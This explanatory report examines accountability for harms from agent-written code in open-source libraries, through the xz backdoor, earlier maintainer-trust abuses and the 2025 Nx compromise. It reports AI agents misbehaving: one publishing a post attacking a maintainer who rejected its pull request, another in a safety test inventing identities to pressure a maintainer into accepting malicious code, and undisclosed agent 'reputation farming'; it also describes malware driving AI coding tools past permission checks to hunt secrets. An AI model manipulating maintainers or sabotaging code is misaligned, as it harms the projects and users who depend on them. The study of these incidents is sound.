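# Accountability for harms from agent-written code in widely used software libraries

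## How code enters a shared library and who answers for it

Open-source software has published source code and a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. Much of it consists of libraries, which are packages of reusable code that do one job, such as compressing files or drawing charts, so that other programmers do not have to write that code themselves. A program that includes a library depends on it, so programmers call the library a dependency. A popular library can be part of thousands of products whose makers have never spoken to the people who maintain it.

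For most of the history of open source, people wrote the changes to these libraries, but AI agents now write some of them. An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out many steps by itself, such as editing files, running tests and submitting the result. On GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, more than 40% of the changes proposed in September 2026 began with an agent's draft, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). When a change does harm, somebody has to find out who made it, explain and repair it, and bear the loss. These responsibilities may fall to three different people or, for some changes, to nobody.

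Suppose a free compression library crashes when it opens certain damaged archives, and someone asks an agent to fix the bug. Without anyone intending harm, the agent writes a fix that stops the crash but also loosens a check on how much data the library may write into memory.

### From pull request to product

The agent starts by copying the project's repository, which holds the code and the history of every change to it. It edits the copy and saves the edits as a commit, a record of the changes with an author's name, a date and a short message. Then it opens a pull request, a proposal that the project adopt the commit. Automated tests usually run at this point. In the example they pass, because the project's test files include damaged archives but none that an attacker has built to overflow the memory.

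A reviewer then reads the proposed lines, asks questions, and either approves the change or sends it back. Projects can require a set number of approvals before anyone merges. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) explains that the company's AI assistant, Copilot, can now submit an approval that counts toward the required number. The feature is off by default. Administrators can limit it to chosen file paths, and any new commit cancels the approval, just as it would cancel a human reviewer's. But a project that turns the feature on and requires only one approval can satisfy its own review rule without a person having read the change.

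The maintainers have the right to merge a proposed change, which means accepting it into the project's code, and they also publish releases. In the example, the maintainer, a volunteer who looks after the library in the evenings, finds the fix plausible and merges it.

Merged changes reach most users only with a release, when the maintainers bundle them, give the bundle a version number and upload it to a registry. A registry is a public service from which programmers download packaged libraries, such as npm for JavaScript, PyPI for Python or RubyGems for Ruby. The right to upload is separate from the right to merge, so someone who steals it can publish code without a pull request or review. For that reason Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about software and AI, counts everyone with publishing rights to any package in a program's network of dependencies as someone who could give attackers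 a way in.

Code spreads from the registry largely by automation. A developer who asks for one library also receives the libraries it depends on, usually without looking at them. *The Reciprocal Impact of Science and Software* (Mockus, 2026) describes the result as a supply chain, a directed network through which value and risk flow from upstream components to downstream products. Code also spreads by copying. A manufacturer can paste a library's source into its own, and a flaw then remains in the copy after the maintainers have repaired the original. As a defence, Willison suggests a "cooldown", a wait of a few days before adopting any new release, in the hope that someone else will spot an attack first. That may work against a planted attack that is easy to notice, but it would do little against the compression fix, which looks and behaves like a repair until it receives a file that triggers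 its flaw.

A router maker now builds the new version into its firmware (the software inside the device) and sells the routers. Months later an attacker discovers the loosened check and takes control of routers across the internet by sending them specially made archives. The attacker destroys one family's files, a loss of 3,000 euros, and stops all trade at a small firm with the same router, a loss of 200,000 euros. The harm comes from an outsider exploiting what an agent wrote by mistake. The questions about causation would be different if an agent's error wiped files without an attacker, as would those about intent if an agent made the change with a harmful aim.

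### The parties

Six parties are involved in this process. The operator is the person or organisation that set the agent running and gave it its task and access. The model provider develops and supplies the AI model the agent runs on, and usually does not know the library exists. The maintainer merged the change and published the release. The project may also have a foundation, a non-profit body that holds its money and trademarks and sets common rules. The Linux Foundation and the Apache Software Foundation do this for many projects, but plenty of small libraries have no foundation. The manufacturer chose the library and sold the product. The users, here the household and the firm, paid the manufacturer and have probably never heard of the library.

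Each party can say that another is responsible. The operator did not write the faulty line and relied on the project to review it. The provider did not choose the task. The volunteer gave the work away, and the manufacturer used a respected library without changing it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described this problem of "many hands" in 1996, before AI agents contributed code. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, returns to it alongside other barriers to accountability she had identified, including the habits of treating bugs as unavoidable and blaming the computer.

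Agents make both habits more tempting. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that if a legal system allocates liability mainly by culpability, the people who design and operate agents could cite the agents' autonomy as an excuse. An operator would then face less liability the less it supervised, when the law should encourage supervision.

### Attribution, answerability and liability

The word "accountability" is too broad to distinguish these positions. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) reports that one review of 217 articles, all on non-governmental organisations, found 113 different conceptions of it. Three narrower terms are easier to work with.

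Attribution is the factual question of which person, organisation or agent made a change. The account name beside each commit in the project's history usually gives a first answer. In the router example, the trail might end at an account that the agent uses, without identifying the operator. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a paper on agent identity in China, treats such a trail as worthless in law, since one can watch an anonymous actor in perfect detail "and still have no defendant". On that view, attribution must lead to a person or organisation that a court can address. This holds for a claim against the operator, but it is too strong for the chain as a whole, because the household knows who made its router.

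Answerability is the duty to explain a change, answer questions about it and help repair it. Cooper and colleagues use political scientist Mark Bovens's definition, in which an actor has an enforceable obligation to explain and justify itself to a forum, which may question it, judge it and possibly impose sanctions. Cranefield and Oren, following earlier work in public administration, divide this process into information, debate and judgment phases. If an agent changed a memory check, for example, its operator would first tell the maintainers what task the agent had and hand over its logs. The maintainers would then ask why the check changed and reach a judgment, which might be to accept no more changes from that operator.

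Cranefield and Oren also list the remedies that people expect, besides an explanation, when a public service fails them: correction of the error, sanctions against those responsible, compensation, and some guarantee that the failure will not recur. Open-source projects can be good at the first and last of these, because they can publish a repaired release within days and add a test to keep the same mistake from coming back, but they seldom have money to compensate anyone.

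Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty, and it need not fall on whoever wrote the code. Cooper and colleagues observe that a society may designate an actor as accountable because it can afford to pay or can give explanations, even if it did not directly cause the harm. The router maker could therefore owe money for a line of code that none of its staff wrote or read, while the volunteer could owe nothing, even though their name is public and they may willingly explain everything.

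Cranefield and Oren consider software agents that give accounts of their conduct and demand accounts from others. An agent with good records could itself handle much of the information phase and reply to a reviewer's questions. They also suggest that a rational agent will put more effort into goals for which it may face sanctions. That fits a coding agent less well, because it has no money to lose and its operator may simply open another account if a project bans the first.

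### Four degrees of autonomy

How much explanation a project can expect depends on how much a person did. Manita and Amari (2026), in *Regulating the Machine Contributor*, a comparison of the AI rules of six open-source organisations, distinguish four modes of contribution:

- AI-assisted: a person makes the change, uses an AI tool as an aid and remains responsible for the result.
- AI-generated: an AI system writes the substance, and a person reviews and submits it.
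- Semi-autonomous: an agent carries out a multi-step task, such as finding a bug, editing the files and testing the fix, but a person controls the final submission.
- Autonomous: an agent opens pull requests or posts comments without a person meaningfully approving each action.

Manita and Amari think project rules go wrong most often by treating these modes as one category. The modes don't fit on a single scale, however. "AI-generated" describes where the text came from, while "semi-autonomous" describes who decides to submit it, so a single change can be both. Human approval can also involve little review. Someone who approves dozens of agent-written fixes in an hour may understand none of them.

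After the attack, how much the maintainers can learn about the compression fix depends on the operator's involvement. An operator who wrote the fix with some AI help can explain why the check changed. One who read the agent's code before sending it can at least say why it looked right. One who sent it without reading it can report the agent's task and little else. If the agent submitted the fix alone, the maintainers may not know whom to ask.

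In February 2026 an agent with the account name crabby-rathbun opened pull requests at matplotlib, a charting library for Python, and at SymPy, a Python library for algebra, and no person vouched for either. Matplotlib closed its request under an existing rule against autonomous agents. SymPy's rules were written for a human using a tool, and its contributors noted that in the agent's case "no human will be held accountable". Manita and Amari caution that these two requests make up most of the direct evidence on fully autonomous contributions, so they show that the gap in accountability exists but not how often it matters.

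The public record gives only a rough idea of how much AI-written code enters widely used libraries. *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (Nesbitt, 2026) examined the repositories behind the most heavily used packages and found that 5.32% of commits in July 2026 carried an explicit marker of AI involvement. An agent's own account appeared as author or committer in only 0.41% of commits. Most marked changes therefore arrive under a person's name, and the marker does not show whether that person studied the change before accepting it. An unknown number of other commits involved AI but carry no marker.

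### The sign-off and the disclaimer

Long before agents arrived, open-source projects had settled on two short texts about responsibility. The Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO) applies when someone contributes code to a project, and the licence's "as is" clause applies when the project distributes that code.

The certificate was a response to a lawsuit in the early 2000s, in which the SCO Group, a software company, claimed that its code had entered the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, without permission. The Linux Foundation's *Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO)* recounts that the kernel's maintainers created a statement for contributors to make about each contribution. They wanted explicit assurance that contributors had the right to provide their code, and a documented chain of who had submitted what.

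Contributors usually sign off on their code by adding a "Signed-off-by" line to the commit message, with a name and an email address. In doing so, a contributor certifies that at least one of three things is true: the contributor created the work, "in whole or in part", and has the right to submit it under the project's licence; the work builds on earlier material that, to the best of the contributor's knowledge, carries a suitable licence; or the work came unmodified from "some other person" who had already certified it. The sign-off is a one-way statement, not a contract or a licence. The contributor also accepts that the record, including personal details, will stay public indefinitely.

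The certificate covers rights to the code, not its quality, so someone could honestly sign off the faulty compression fix and the attacker would still get in. The sign-off line gives a later investigator a name, which helps with attribution and provides someone to question.

All of this assumes that a person is certifying the code. That person makes a promise about their own rights and knowledge, and others rely on it because the person can suffer if it is false. Manita and Amari write that agents have no legal standing to make warranties, no insurable liability and no means of putting things right downstream. An agent can still add the sign-off line. Git, the standard tool for recording changes, has an option that inserts it, and the automated check that many projects use tests whether the line is present and correctly formatted.

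The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids agents from adding a sign-off, because only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). The human submitter must review all AI-generated code, check the licensing, sign, and take "full responsibility for the contribution". This duty is much wider than the DCO's own wording because it covers the quality of the code as well as the right to submit it. The same rules forbid an AI assistant that has found a bug from sending anything itself.

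If an agent wrote every line, the person who signs cannot easily claim to have created the work even in part, and the option for passing on someone else's work requires another person to have certified it. The text, which dates from 2004 and 2006, has no option for code that no human wrote. Signers presumably rely on their own share in directing and editing the work, or on the option for earlier material.

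Common open-source licences, including the MIT and Apache licences, provide software "as is", with no warranty, meaning no promise that the code works or suits any purpose. The people who wrote it or hold the copyright accept no liability for damage from its use. This arrangement is easy to defend, because users get the code for free and few volunteers would publish a library that a router maker might one day use if they had to carry the risk themselves. Under the Apache licence, a company that passes the software on may offer its own customers a warranty, but only on its own behalf.

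In 1996, Nissenbaum listed "ownership without liability" among her barriers to accountability, with the software industry and its terms of service in mind. Her complaint has less force against a volunteer who earns nothing from a library than against a manufacturer that earns money from a router containing it and wants to use the volunteer's disclaimer to avoid liability.

This clause also presupposes people, because a disclaimer removes a duty that someone might otherwise owe, and an agent owes none. The Apache licence defines a contributor as an individual or a legal entity. It is unclear whether the operator or the model provider could invoke the clause, since an operator who never read the fix is hard to regard as its author, and the provider submitted nothing to the project. Whether the clause binds a household that never saw the licence depends on national law.

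A project can disclaim liability and still accept that it must answer for its code. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) reproduces a rule from the maintainers of uv, a tool for installing Python packages. Under that rule, contributors remain responsible for what they publish, and the maintainers are responsible for what they "merge and release". Uv's licences still carry the usual disclaimers. In the router example, a volunteer who followed the rule would explain the merge, repair the check and publish a corrected version, but the household and the firm would still need to find someone to compensate them.

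## The xz backdoor and earlier abuses of maintainers' trust

Signing off a change and answering questions about it both assume that others can find the contributor. An attack on XZ Utils, a set of free file-compression programs, showed what happens when they can't. Nearly every Linux system includes its library, liblzma, which one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained for years, as LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* recounts. Between 2021 and 2024, somebody using the name Jia Tan won Collin's trust, obtained the right to publish releases and used it to ship a backdoor, a hidden way into other people's computers. A person or group made this change maliciously, and nothing in the public record suggests that an AI agent was involved.

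### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

The programmer Russ Cox compiled *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) from emails and commits within days of the discovery. It shows that the account first wrote to the project's mailing list on 29 October 2021, with a harmless patch that added a settings file for text editors. More small patches followed, and they seem fine in retrospect. Collin merged the first commit with Jia Tan's email address as author in February 2022.

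In April 2022 an account called Jigar Kumar began to complain that one of Jia Tan's patches was still waiting, although Collin had already merged four others. In May another account, Dennis Ens, asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of xz. Collin apologised for his slowness and said that Jia Tan had been helping him privately and might take on a bigger role. Kumar became harsher in June, writing that "Progress will not happen until there is new maintainer" and that Collin had lost interest. Collin replied that he hadn't lost interest, that long-term mental health issues had limited what he could do, and that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". About two weeks later Ens expressed sympathy and suggested that Collin hand over one of the two versions to somebody else.

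By the end of that month Collin was calling Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already". Many of the complainers' email addresses have never turned up anywhere else on the internet, even in leaked data, an observation Cox credits to the journalist Brian Krebs. Cox thinks someone probably invented these complainers to push Collin into sharing control. That inference is a good one, but Collin could not easily have made it at the time, because each message on its own reads like the impatience that volunteers get from real users.

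Jia Tan gained control of xz in small steps. The account joined the project's GitHub organisation in October 2022, was merging changes directly by the end of December and published its first release, version 5.4.2, in March 2023. Two days later, it redirected bug reports to itself from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that finds faults in open-source programs by feeding them malformed input. In January 2024, it moved the project's web page to a location it controlled. After these changes, anyone who found a problem with xz would probably have reported it to Jia Tan.

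Another newcomer, "Hans Jansen", had meanwhile sent patches that let the library choose a faster version of one function at startup. Collin reworked the last patch and Jia Tan merged it. The change looked like an ordinary speed improvement, and Cox says that taken alone it might have been innocent, but the backdoor later depended on it.

### A backdoor in two parts

On 23 February 2024 Jia Tan added new test files to the repository, with most of the backdoor hidden inside them. A compression library needs sample archives, including damaged ones, to check that it handles them properly. These are binary files, which a reviewer can't read like source code, and for years the project's own notes had described many of them as having no better source than the files themselves. The next release had no tests that used the new files, as Andres Freund, the engineer who uncovered the attack, found a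 month later.

The other part was a build script, the instructions that turn source code into a working program. Jia Tan put the altered script only into the release archive, the bundle that Linux distributions download when they prepare a new version for their users. (A distribution, such as Debian or Fedora, is a complete operating system assembled from thousands of separate projects.) Release archives often contain build files that are missing from the repository, so an extra one looked normal. During a build, the script checked whether the build was the kind that distributions run. If so, it extracted the hidden code from the test files and put it into liblzma.

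Someone who read every line in the repository would therefore have found odd test files but nothing that activated them. In his statement on the project's website, Tukaani's *xz backdoor* (2024), Collin also says that the files are harmless without the trigger, which was never in the repository.

The backdoor targeted OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to remote servers. OpenSSH does not use liblzma directly, but Debian and several other distributions patch it to report its status to systemd, the software that starts and supervises services on most Linux machines. The patch used systemd's library, which depended on liblzma. The login server therefore loaded the altered code, which took over a step in checking login keys. An attacker could then send hidden commands at the start of a connection, and the server would run them without a login. Distributions that had not patched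 OpenSSH this way, such as Arch Linux, were not exposed by that route.

A server owner harmed by the backdoor would have faced the problem of many hands, in which so many parties contribute to a harm that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. OpenSSH's developers never chose xz, the distributions patched OpenSSH only to get status messages, and systemd's developers used a respected library for its ordinary purpose.

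The attack nearly failed several times before anyone understood it. Users of the Gentoo distribution reported crashes on the day version 5.6.0 was released. In early March, a memory-checking tool began to show errors on Red Hat's systems. Jia Tan responded with apparent fixes and on 9 March released version 5.6.1, which contained a revised backdoor. By then, systemd's developers were removing its link to liblzma for unrelated reasons. The backdoor relied on that link, and Cox relays a suggestion that the planned removal hurried the attacker. In late March, Hans Jansen returned to ask Debian to adopt 5.6.1, with support from more email addresses that nobody could find elsewhere. Jia Tan made the same request to Ubuntu on 28 March.

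That same day Freund, who works for Microsoft, privately warned Debian and the other distributions. He went public on 29 March, 34 days after the release of 5.6.0. His message to the oss-security mailing list, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), explains that logins on a Debian test system had been using too much processor time. A failed login that used to take 0.3 seconds now took 0.8. He first suspected that somebody had tampered with Debian's package, then traced the fault to the xz project itself. He did not file a bug with the project because it appeared to be involved. He was right to be careful, because until 30 March mail to the bug-reporting address went to Jia Tan as well as to Collin.

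### No defendant, and a long list of repairers

The release was easy to trace to an account. Tukaani states that Jia Tan created and signed both backdoored archives, so they would have passed a signature check. Freund considered whether somebody had broken into an honest maintainer's computer, but thought this less likely because someone had used the account to discuss the supposed fixes on several mailing lists over a number of weeks.

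No one has yet traced the Jia Tan account to a person. Investigators studied the time zones and working hours in the commit records, but a time zone is a setting on the sender's own computer, and a reply on the Openwall security project's mailing list (2024) pointed out that Jia Tan could have faked it. Records kept by others can also mislead. On 5 April 2024, GitHub closed all of xz's open pull requests and attributed the closures to Collin. One sabotaged commit from February lists Collin as the committer. Cox isn't certain whether Collin missed a subtle error or somebody forged his name, but leans towards the first explanation.

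*Half a Second* (Mastronardi, 2026), a book about the attack last updated in July 2026, says that nobody has ever identified the operator and perhaps nobody will. The only claim of responsibility is reported in King's *Chinese Government official's son gloats about multi-year hack targeting Australian intelligence agencies*, which describes chat messages in which an unnamed Chinese citizen boasted of having led the attack with two accomplices. The messages date from two days after Freund's warning, when anybody could have read about the backdoor, and they have not been publicly confirmed. As of early December 2026, nobody had been publicly charged or officially named as the culprit.

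The repair work fell on people who had done nothing wrong, and Debian and Red Hat had nobody to bill for it. Debian went back to an older version and stopped building packages while it rebuilt its build machines, in case the code had spread to them. Red Hat treated all of its own machines that ran the affected Fedora versions as tainted and had them reinstalled. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, postponed a test release and rebuilt its packages because it could not guarantee by its original deadline that the backdoor had not affected other packages, according to the encyclopedia article *XZ Utils backdoor*. This disruption was modest compared with the harm a successful attack would have caused. The bad versions had reached mostly pre-release systems, and LWN judged soon afterwards that the backdoor had apparently been discovered before anyone exploited it.

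GitHub suspended Collin's account along with Jia Tan's and restored it on 2 April. He moved the project back to web addresses that only he controlled, reviewed the history of changes, and on 29 May published his review notes with a clean version, 5.6.2. He opened an account for donations the following January. In August 2025, researchers at the security company Binarly found that several old Debian images on Docker Hub, a site for ready-made software environments, still contained the backdoor. Debian's developers chose to leave the images there as historical artefacts.

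Collin was answerable for xz, in the sense used in the previous section, and met that duty about as well as one person could. It is harder to argue that he was also at fault. He had watched Jia Tan do useful work for more than a year before the account could merge changes itself. Employers hire people on less evidence, although they do check identities, which a volunteer project normally cannot do.

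### Three earlier cases

In 2018 Dominic Tarr, the author of many small JavaScript packages, handed one of them to a stranger. The package, event-stream, helps programs process data piece by piece and had about two million downloads a week. Tarr earned nothing from it and no longer used it, so when someone using the account name right9ctrl offered by email to maintain it, Tarr agreed. The new maintainer added a dependency called flatmap-stream. A later version of that dependency carried encrypted code that became active only inside Copay, a Bitcoin wallet, where it tried to steal the keys to large balances. Another developer noticed the code in November, and npm, the registry, removed the package.

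BitPay, the maker of Copay, had to publish a clean version and tell customers to move their money to new wallets. Right9ctrl remained anonymous, so much of the anger was directed at Tarr, the only identifiable person involved. Tarr replied that people who depend on a package should pay for its upkeep or help with it. This is a fair answer to companies that had built products on free work, but less fair to Copay's customers, who had never heard of event-stream and could have done neither.

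The University of Minnesota case went differently because the kernel's maintainers had somebody to sanction. In 2020, two researchers there, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, tested whether an attacker could get security flaws into the Linux kernel by hiding them in small fixes that looked useful. They sent a handful of patches under invented names, intending to stop any flawed one before it was merged, and then wrote a paper about it under their own names. In April 2021, after the same research group sent more poor patches, the senior kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman refused further contributions from the whole university and began removing its earlier ones.

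The university suspended the research, and the researchers apologised and withdrew their paper. Kernel developers reviewed more than 400 of the university's past commits, found most of them sound and fixed the rest. Of the cases here, only this one had a complete process of accountability: the researchers explained what they had sent, the kernel community questioned them, and a penalty followed. The penalty also affected students and staff who had no part in the experiment, and volunteers did the checking. But it worked because the university wanted to protect its reputation, whereas Jia Tan could simply stop replying.

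In the third case, the maintainer did the damage. Marak Squires had created colors, which adds colour to text in a terminal, and faker, which produces made-up data for testing. Squires had previously complained about large companies profiting from unpaid work. In January 2022, Squires published a version of colors that printed garbage in an endless loop and a version of faker with its working code removed. Programs that automatically installed the new versions broke, including a widely used Amazon toolkit for setting up cloud services.

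Everyone knew at once that Squires was responsible, and the releases were genuine, but it was unclear which duty he had broken. Both packages' licences disclaimed any warranty, and an author is free to stop supplying working code. Deliberately breaking other people's programs is different, and many legal systems don't let a disclaimer excuse intentional harm, but no court had to decide the matter. Instead, npm restored a working version of colors, GitHub suspended Squires' account, and a group of developers continued faker as a new project.

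Knowing who was responsible was enough for a sanction in the Minnesota case and a suspension in the colors case, but it didn't get anyone compensated. Like Tarr and Collin, maintainers dealing with an agent behind a new account don't even know who is responsible.

### Time and effort as a barrier

*Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (2026) describes open-source projects as traditionally relying on a mixture of identity, reputation and process. In the xz case, nobody had verified Jia Tan's identity, and by 2024 the attacker using that name ran much of the process. The project was left relying on reputation, which Jia Tan had earned with real work. The paper cautions that reputation "cannot fully stand in for evidence about a specific change". People accepted the xz test files, for example, because of who had added them.

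Reputation still gave some protection, because it took a long time to fake. The xz attacker spent more than two years on competent programming and patient correspondence before the attack, and Freund's message made all that work useless overnight. Few people have the means to try this, and those who do will not try it on hundreds of projects at once. The protection was always uneven, since right9ctrl needed only an email to gain access and Squires already had it.

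Effort also protected projects at the level of single patches, because a plausible patch used to require sustained work and knowledge of the project. This limited how many patches maintainers had to review. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI tools weaken this limit while maintainers have no more hours than before. The study examined over two million pull requests and issues from 294 widely used projects, and compared 2025 with a projection of earlier trends. The number of pull requests rose and the share that maintainers merged fell. For people who contributed only once, the merge rate was 18.18% below the projection. The method can't separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed in 2025, but maintainers' accounts collected for the study describe the same pattern. One maintainer had seen people building realistic-looking GitHub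 profiles to carry out supply-chain attacks.

An agent can build such a profile quickly. *Human-AI Collaboration and the Transformation of Software Engineering Work* (2026) cites a developer who submitted 164 agent-written pull requests in three days, nearly as many as the 176 human-written ones of the three years before. An account called Kai Gritun appeared on GitHub on 1 February 2026. According to CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026), within days it had opened 103 pull requests in 95 repositories and had code accepted in 22 projects. Its profile did not mention that it was an agent. Nolan Lawson, who maintains a JavaScript database, found out only because it emailed him to offer its services. Lawson's employer, the security company Socket, calls building a record this way "reputation farming".

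Nobody found anything malicious in Kai Gritun's code, and having a few patches accepted gives a contributor far less access than the right to publish releases. Collin shared control only after months of private help from someone he had come to rely on. But an agent can also provide months of help, and it can do so at many projects at once, under a different name at each.

Maintainers have become warier, and they are less likely to merge agents' pull requests than humans'. This suspicion might offset the lower cost of attempting an attack with agents, but a rough calculation suggests that it would have to grow a great deal. If one attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, an attacker spends *c*/*p* on average for each success. Suppose agents reduce the cost of an attempt to a hundredth, and warier maintainers reduce the chance of success to a tenth. A success then costs a tenth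 of what it used to. These figures are invented, but the formula shows that successful attacks become cheaper unless *p* falls by at least as large a factor as *c*.

Pressuring Collin also took labour, since somebody had to write as Kumar, Ens and Jansen and keep the three personas distinct. Agents reduce this labour too. Willison (2026) recounts that when the matplotlib maintainer Scott Shambaugh closed a pull request from the crabby-rathbun agent, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and linked to it in the discussion. In July 2026 an agent went further during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how the agent invented several identities to press a maintainer into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026)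 reports that the attempt lasted 34 hours.

Some projects have responded by no longer accepting code from outsiders. *Open Source Stewardship Communities* (2026), a study of such projects, attributes this to the effort of writing code falling faster than the effort of deciding whether to accept it. Closing a project to outsiders protects it from strangers with false reputations, but also removes the usual route by which users become contributors and then maintainers. Afroz and colleagues expect these projects to decline slowly as their maintainers leave. The last maintainer would then have too much work and nobody to share it, as Collin did when the first complaints arrived.

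## The Nx compromise of 2025: an agent-written flaw approved by humans

The attacker who used the name Jia Tan spent more than a year earning the right to publish xz. In August 2025, another attacker gained the ability to publish Nx, a tool for building and testing JavaScript programs, three days after the project merged a faulty script. The pull request that introduced the script carried a label crediting Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the project's rules required a person to approve it. Nothing suggests that anyone who wrote or approved the script meant harm, and as in the router example, an outsider exploited a mistake.

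Nx had over 4.6 million downloads a week, according to Gooding's *Nx Investigation Reveals GitHub Actions Workflow Exploit Led to npm Token Theft* (2025). Developers run it on computers that often hold credentials for their employers' code and servers, so a malicious version could reach far more than the programs they were building.

### From a pull request title to the publishing token

The script was a workflow, a file of instructions that GitHub runs on its own servers when a chosen event occurs. This one checked whether pull request titles followed the project's format. The Nx team's security advisory, of which CIRCL's *MAL-2025-41440* (2025) is a copy, dates the merge to 4:31 p.m. US Eastern time on 21 August. (CIRCL is Luxembourg's computer incident response centre.)

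One line of the workflow printed the title of each pull request. GitHub pastes the title into the command before passing the command to the shell, the program that runs it. If the title contains a command inside `$( )`, the shell runs that too. Anyone with a GitHub account can open a pull request and choose its title, so a stranger could run commands on the server. A safer workflow stores the title in a variable, which the shell treats as plain text.

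The flaw would have mattered less under GitHub's ordinary trigger for pull requests, which gives outsiders' pull requests limited permissions. Nx's workflow instead used `pull_request_target`, which runs with the project's own permissions. In *S1ngularity*, the company's postmortem, Strumpflohner explains that those permissions were broad because the repository still had an old GitHub default that let workflows write to the project as well as read it. GitHub made read-only access the default for new repositories in February 2023 but left existing ones unchanged.

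A security researcher, Adnan Khan, spotted the flaw within hours and described it publicly on X. The Nx team saw the post the next afternoon and removed the workflow from the main branch 28 minutes later. It then switched on CodeQL, GitHub's tool for finding security flaws in code, which found nothing critical. That result meant little because the workflow was already gone from the main branch. The team knew that the title check had no access to passwords or keys, but did not yet understand how an attacker could use it to reach any.

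A repository can have many branches, which are parallel versions of the same project, and some of Nx's old branches still contained the workflow. The trigger uses the version of the workflow on the branch that a pull request asks to change. An attacker could therefore run the deleted check by aiming a pull request at an outdated branch, and Nx's team believes that somebody did so on 24 August. The attack then took four steps:

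1. Commands in the pull request's title obtained a temporary GitHub token, a string that works like a password, with write access to the repository.
2. With this token, the attacker created a branch containing a malicious script and started the project's publishing workflow on it. Nx had allowed people to start that workflow by hand, which also let programs start it.
3. The publishing workflow had access to Nx's npm token, and the malicious script sent that token to an outside address.
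4. The attacker deleted branches and workflow records to hide the traces.

The attacker never needed to change the main branch, which had its own protection. Two days later, the attacker used the stolen token to upload malicious packages directly to npm.

### Four hours on npm

The first malicious versions appeared at 6:32 p.m. on 26 August. According to the timeline in CIRCL's copy of the advisory, a user reported the problem on GitHub at 8:30, a member of the Nx team noticed at 9:58, and npm removed most of the packages at 10:44, four hours and twelve minutes after the first appeared. Snyk's *Weaponizing AI Coding Agents for Malware in the Nx Malicious Package* (2025) gives the duration as about five hours and twenty minutes, which matches the time until publishing access was revoked. Two companion packages stayed available until 6:20 the next morning. The malicious versions lacked the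 provenance record that Nx's recent genuine releases carried. This helped the team see that the versions had not come from its own pipeline, but npm still let people install them.

During installation, a script collected GitHub and npm tokens, keys for logging in to servers and other credentials, and published them in a new public repository under the victim's GitHub account. Some victims had never chosen to install Nx. The company's extension for the VS Code editor, Nx Console, downloaded the latest release of Nx just to check the version number, so opening the editor was enough to run the script.

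The script also looked for AI tools on the victim's computer. If it found Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q, it started them with options meant to bypass their permission checks and prompted them to list files worth stealing. The security company Wiz examined a large sample of the leaked data and reported in *s1ngularity's Aftermath* that the AI search succeeded in under a quarter of cases and that about 20,000 stolen files contained fewer than 100 valid secrets. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. Most of the valuable secrets came from the script's ordinary code, so these AI tools added little to the harm.

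Wiz counts more than 1,700 users whose secrets became public, and over 2,000 distinct secrets that investigators verified. GitHub disabled the public repositories after about eight hours, but Wiz's *s1ngularity* (2025) points out that attackers could have copied them by then. More than a day after that, almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked. From 28 August, somebody used such tokens to make over 6,700 private repositories public. These came from at least 480 accounts, two thirds of which belonged to organisations. GitHub cancelled most of the remaining tokens only after this second wave.

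Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes one of the later break-ins, which Google's incident responders investigated. An employee of the victim company opened a code editor with Nx Console, and the malware stole the employee's GitHub token. A group that Google calls UNC6426 used the token to get into the company's Amazon cloud account and made itself an administrator within 72 hours. It copied files and destroyed production servers and databases. Datadog Security Labs' *Learnings from recent npm compromises* connects the Nx theft to Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through npm packages in September 2025, helped by stolen tokens that nobody had replaced.

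### How much of the workflow Claude Code wrote

OSV's *MAL-2025-41443* (2025), another copy of the advisory, links the faulty workflow to pull request 32458. A developer's blog post, *Analysis of the NPM s1ngularity attack*, says the pull request was labelled "Generated with Claude Code". On 1 September, Snyk added to its account that the contribution "is estimated to have been generated by Claude Code", but did not explain the estimate. Nx's advisory and postmortem discuss the workflow at length, but neither mentions that an agent helped write it.

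The label is good evidence that Claude Code took part, since nobody at Nx had an obvious reason to invent it. It does not show which lines came from the agent, what the developer asked for, or whether the developer read the result before submitting it. An agent therefore probably wrote the unsafe line, but Nx has not confirmed this in either document.

The evidence for human approval is also indirect. Strumpflohner says that every pull request at Nx needs explicit approval from at least one person responsible for that part of the code. Somebody presumably approved this one, but the postmortem does not describe the review.

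### The Snowflake connector

A dispute in 2026 showed how misleading such a credit can be. Snowflake, a cloud database company, publishes a library that lets programs written for Microsoft's .NET platform use its databases. A workflow in the library's repository passed the title of each new issue, such as a bug report, to Jira, which the company uses internally to track work. A change that went live on 18 June 2026 replaced a safe way of handling the title with one that pasted it directly into a command, much as Nx's workflow had done.

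Five days later an autonomous security agent run by Wiz found the flaw. It wrote an attack, corrected it after an error, and obtained a token that could read Snowflake's engineering and security projects in Jira. Wiz (2026) reported the flaw under Snowflake's disclosure programme, and Snowflake repaired the workflow the same day. Snowflake said its investigation found no evidence of unauthorised access. No release of the library contained the flaw.

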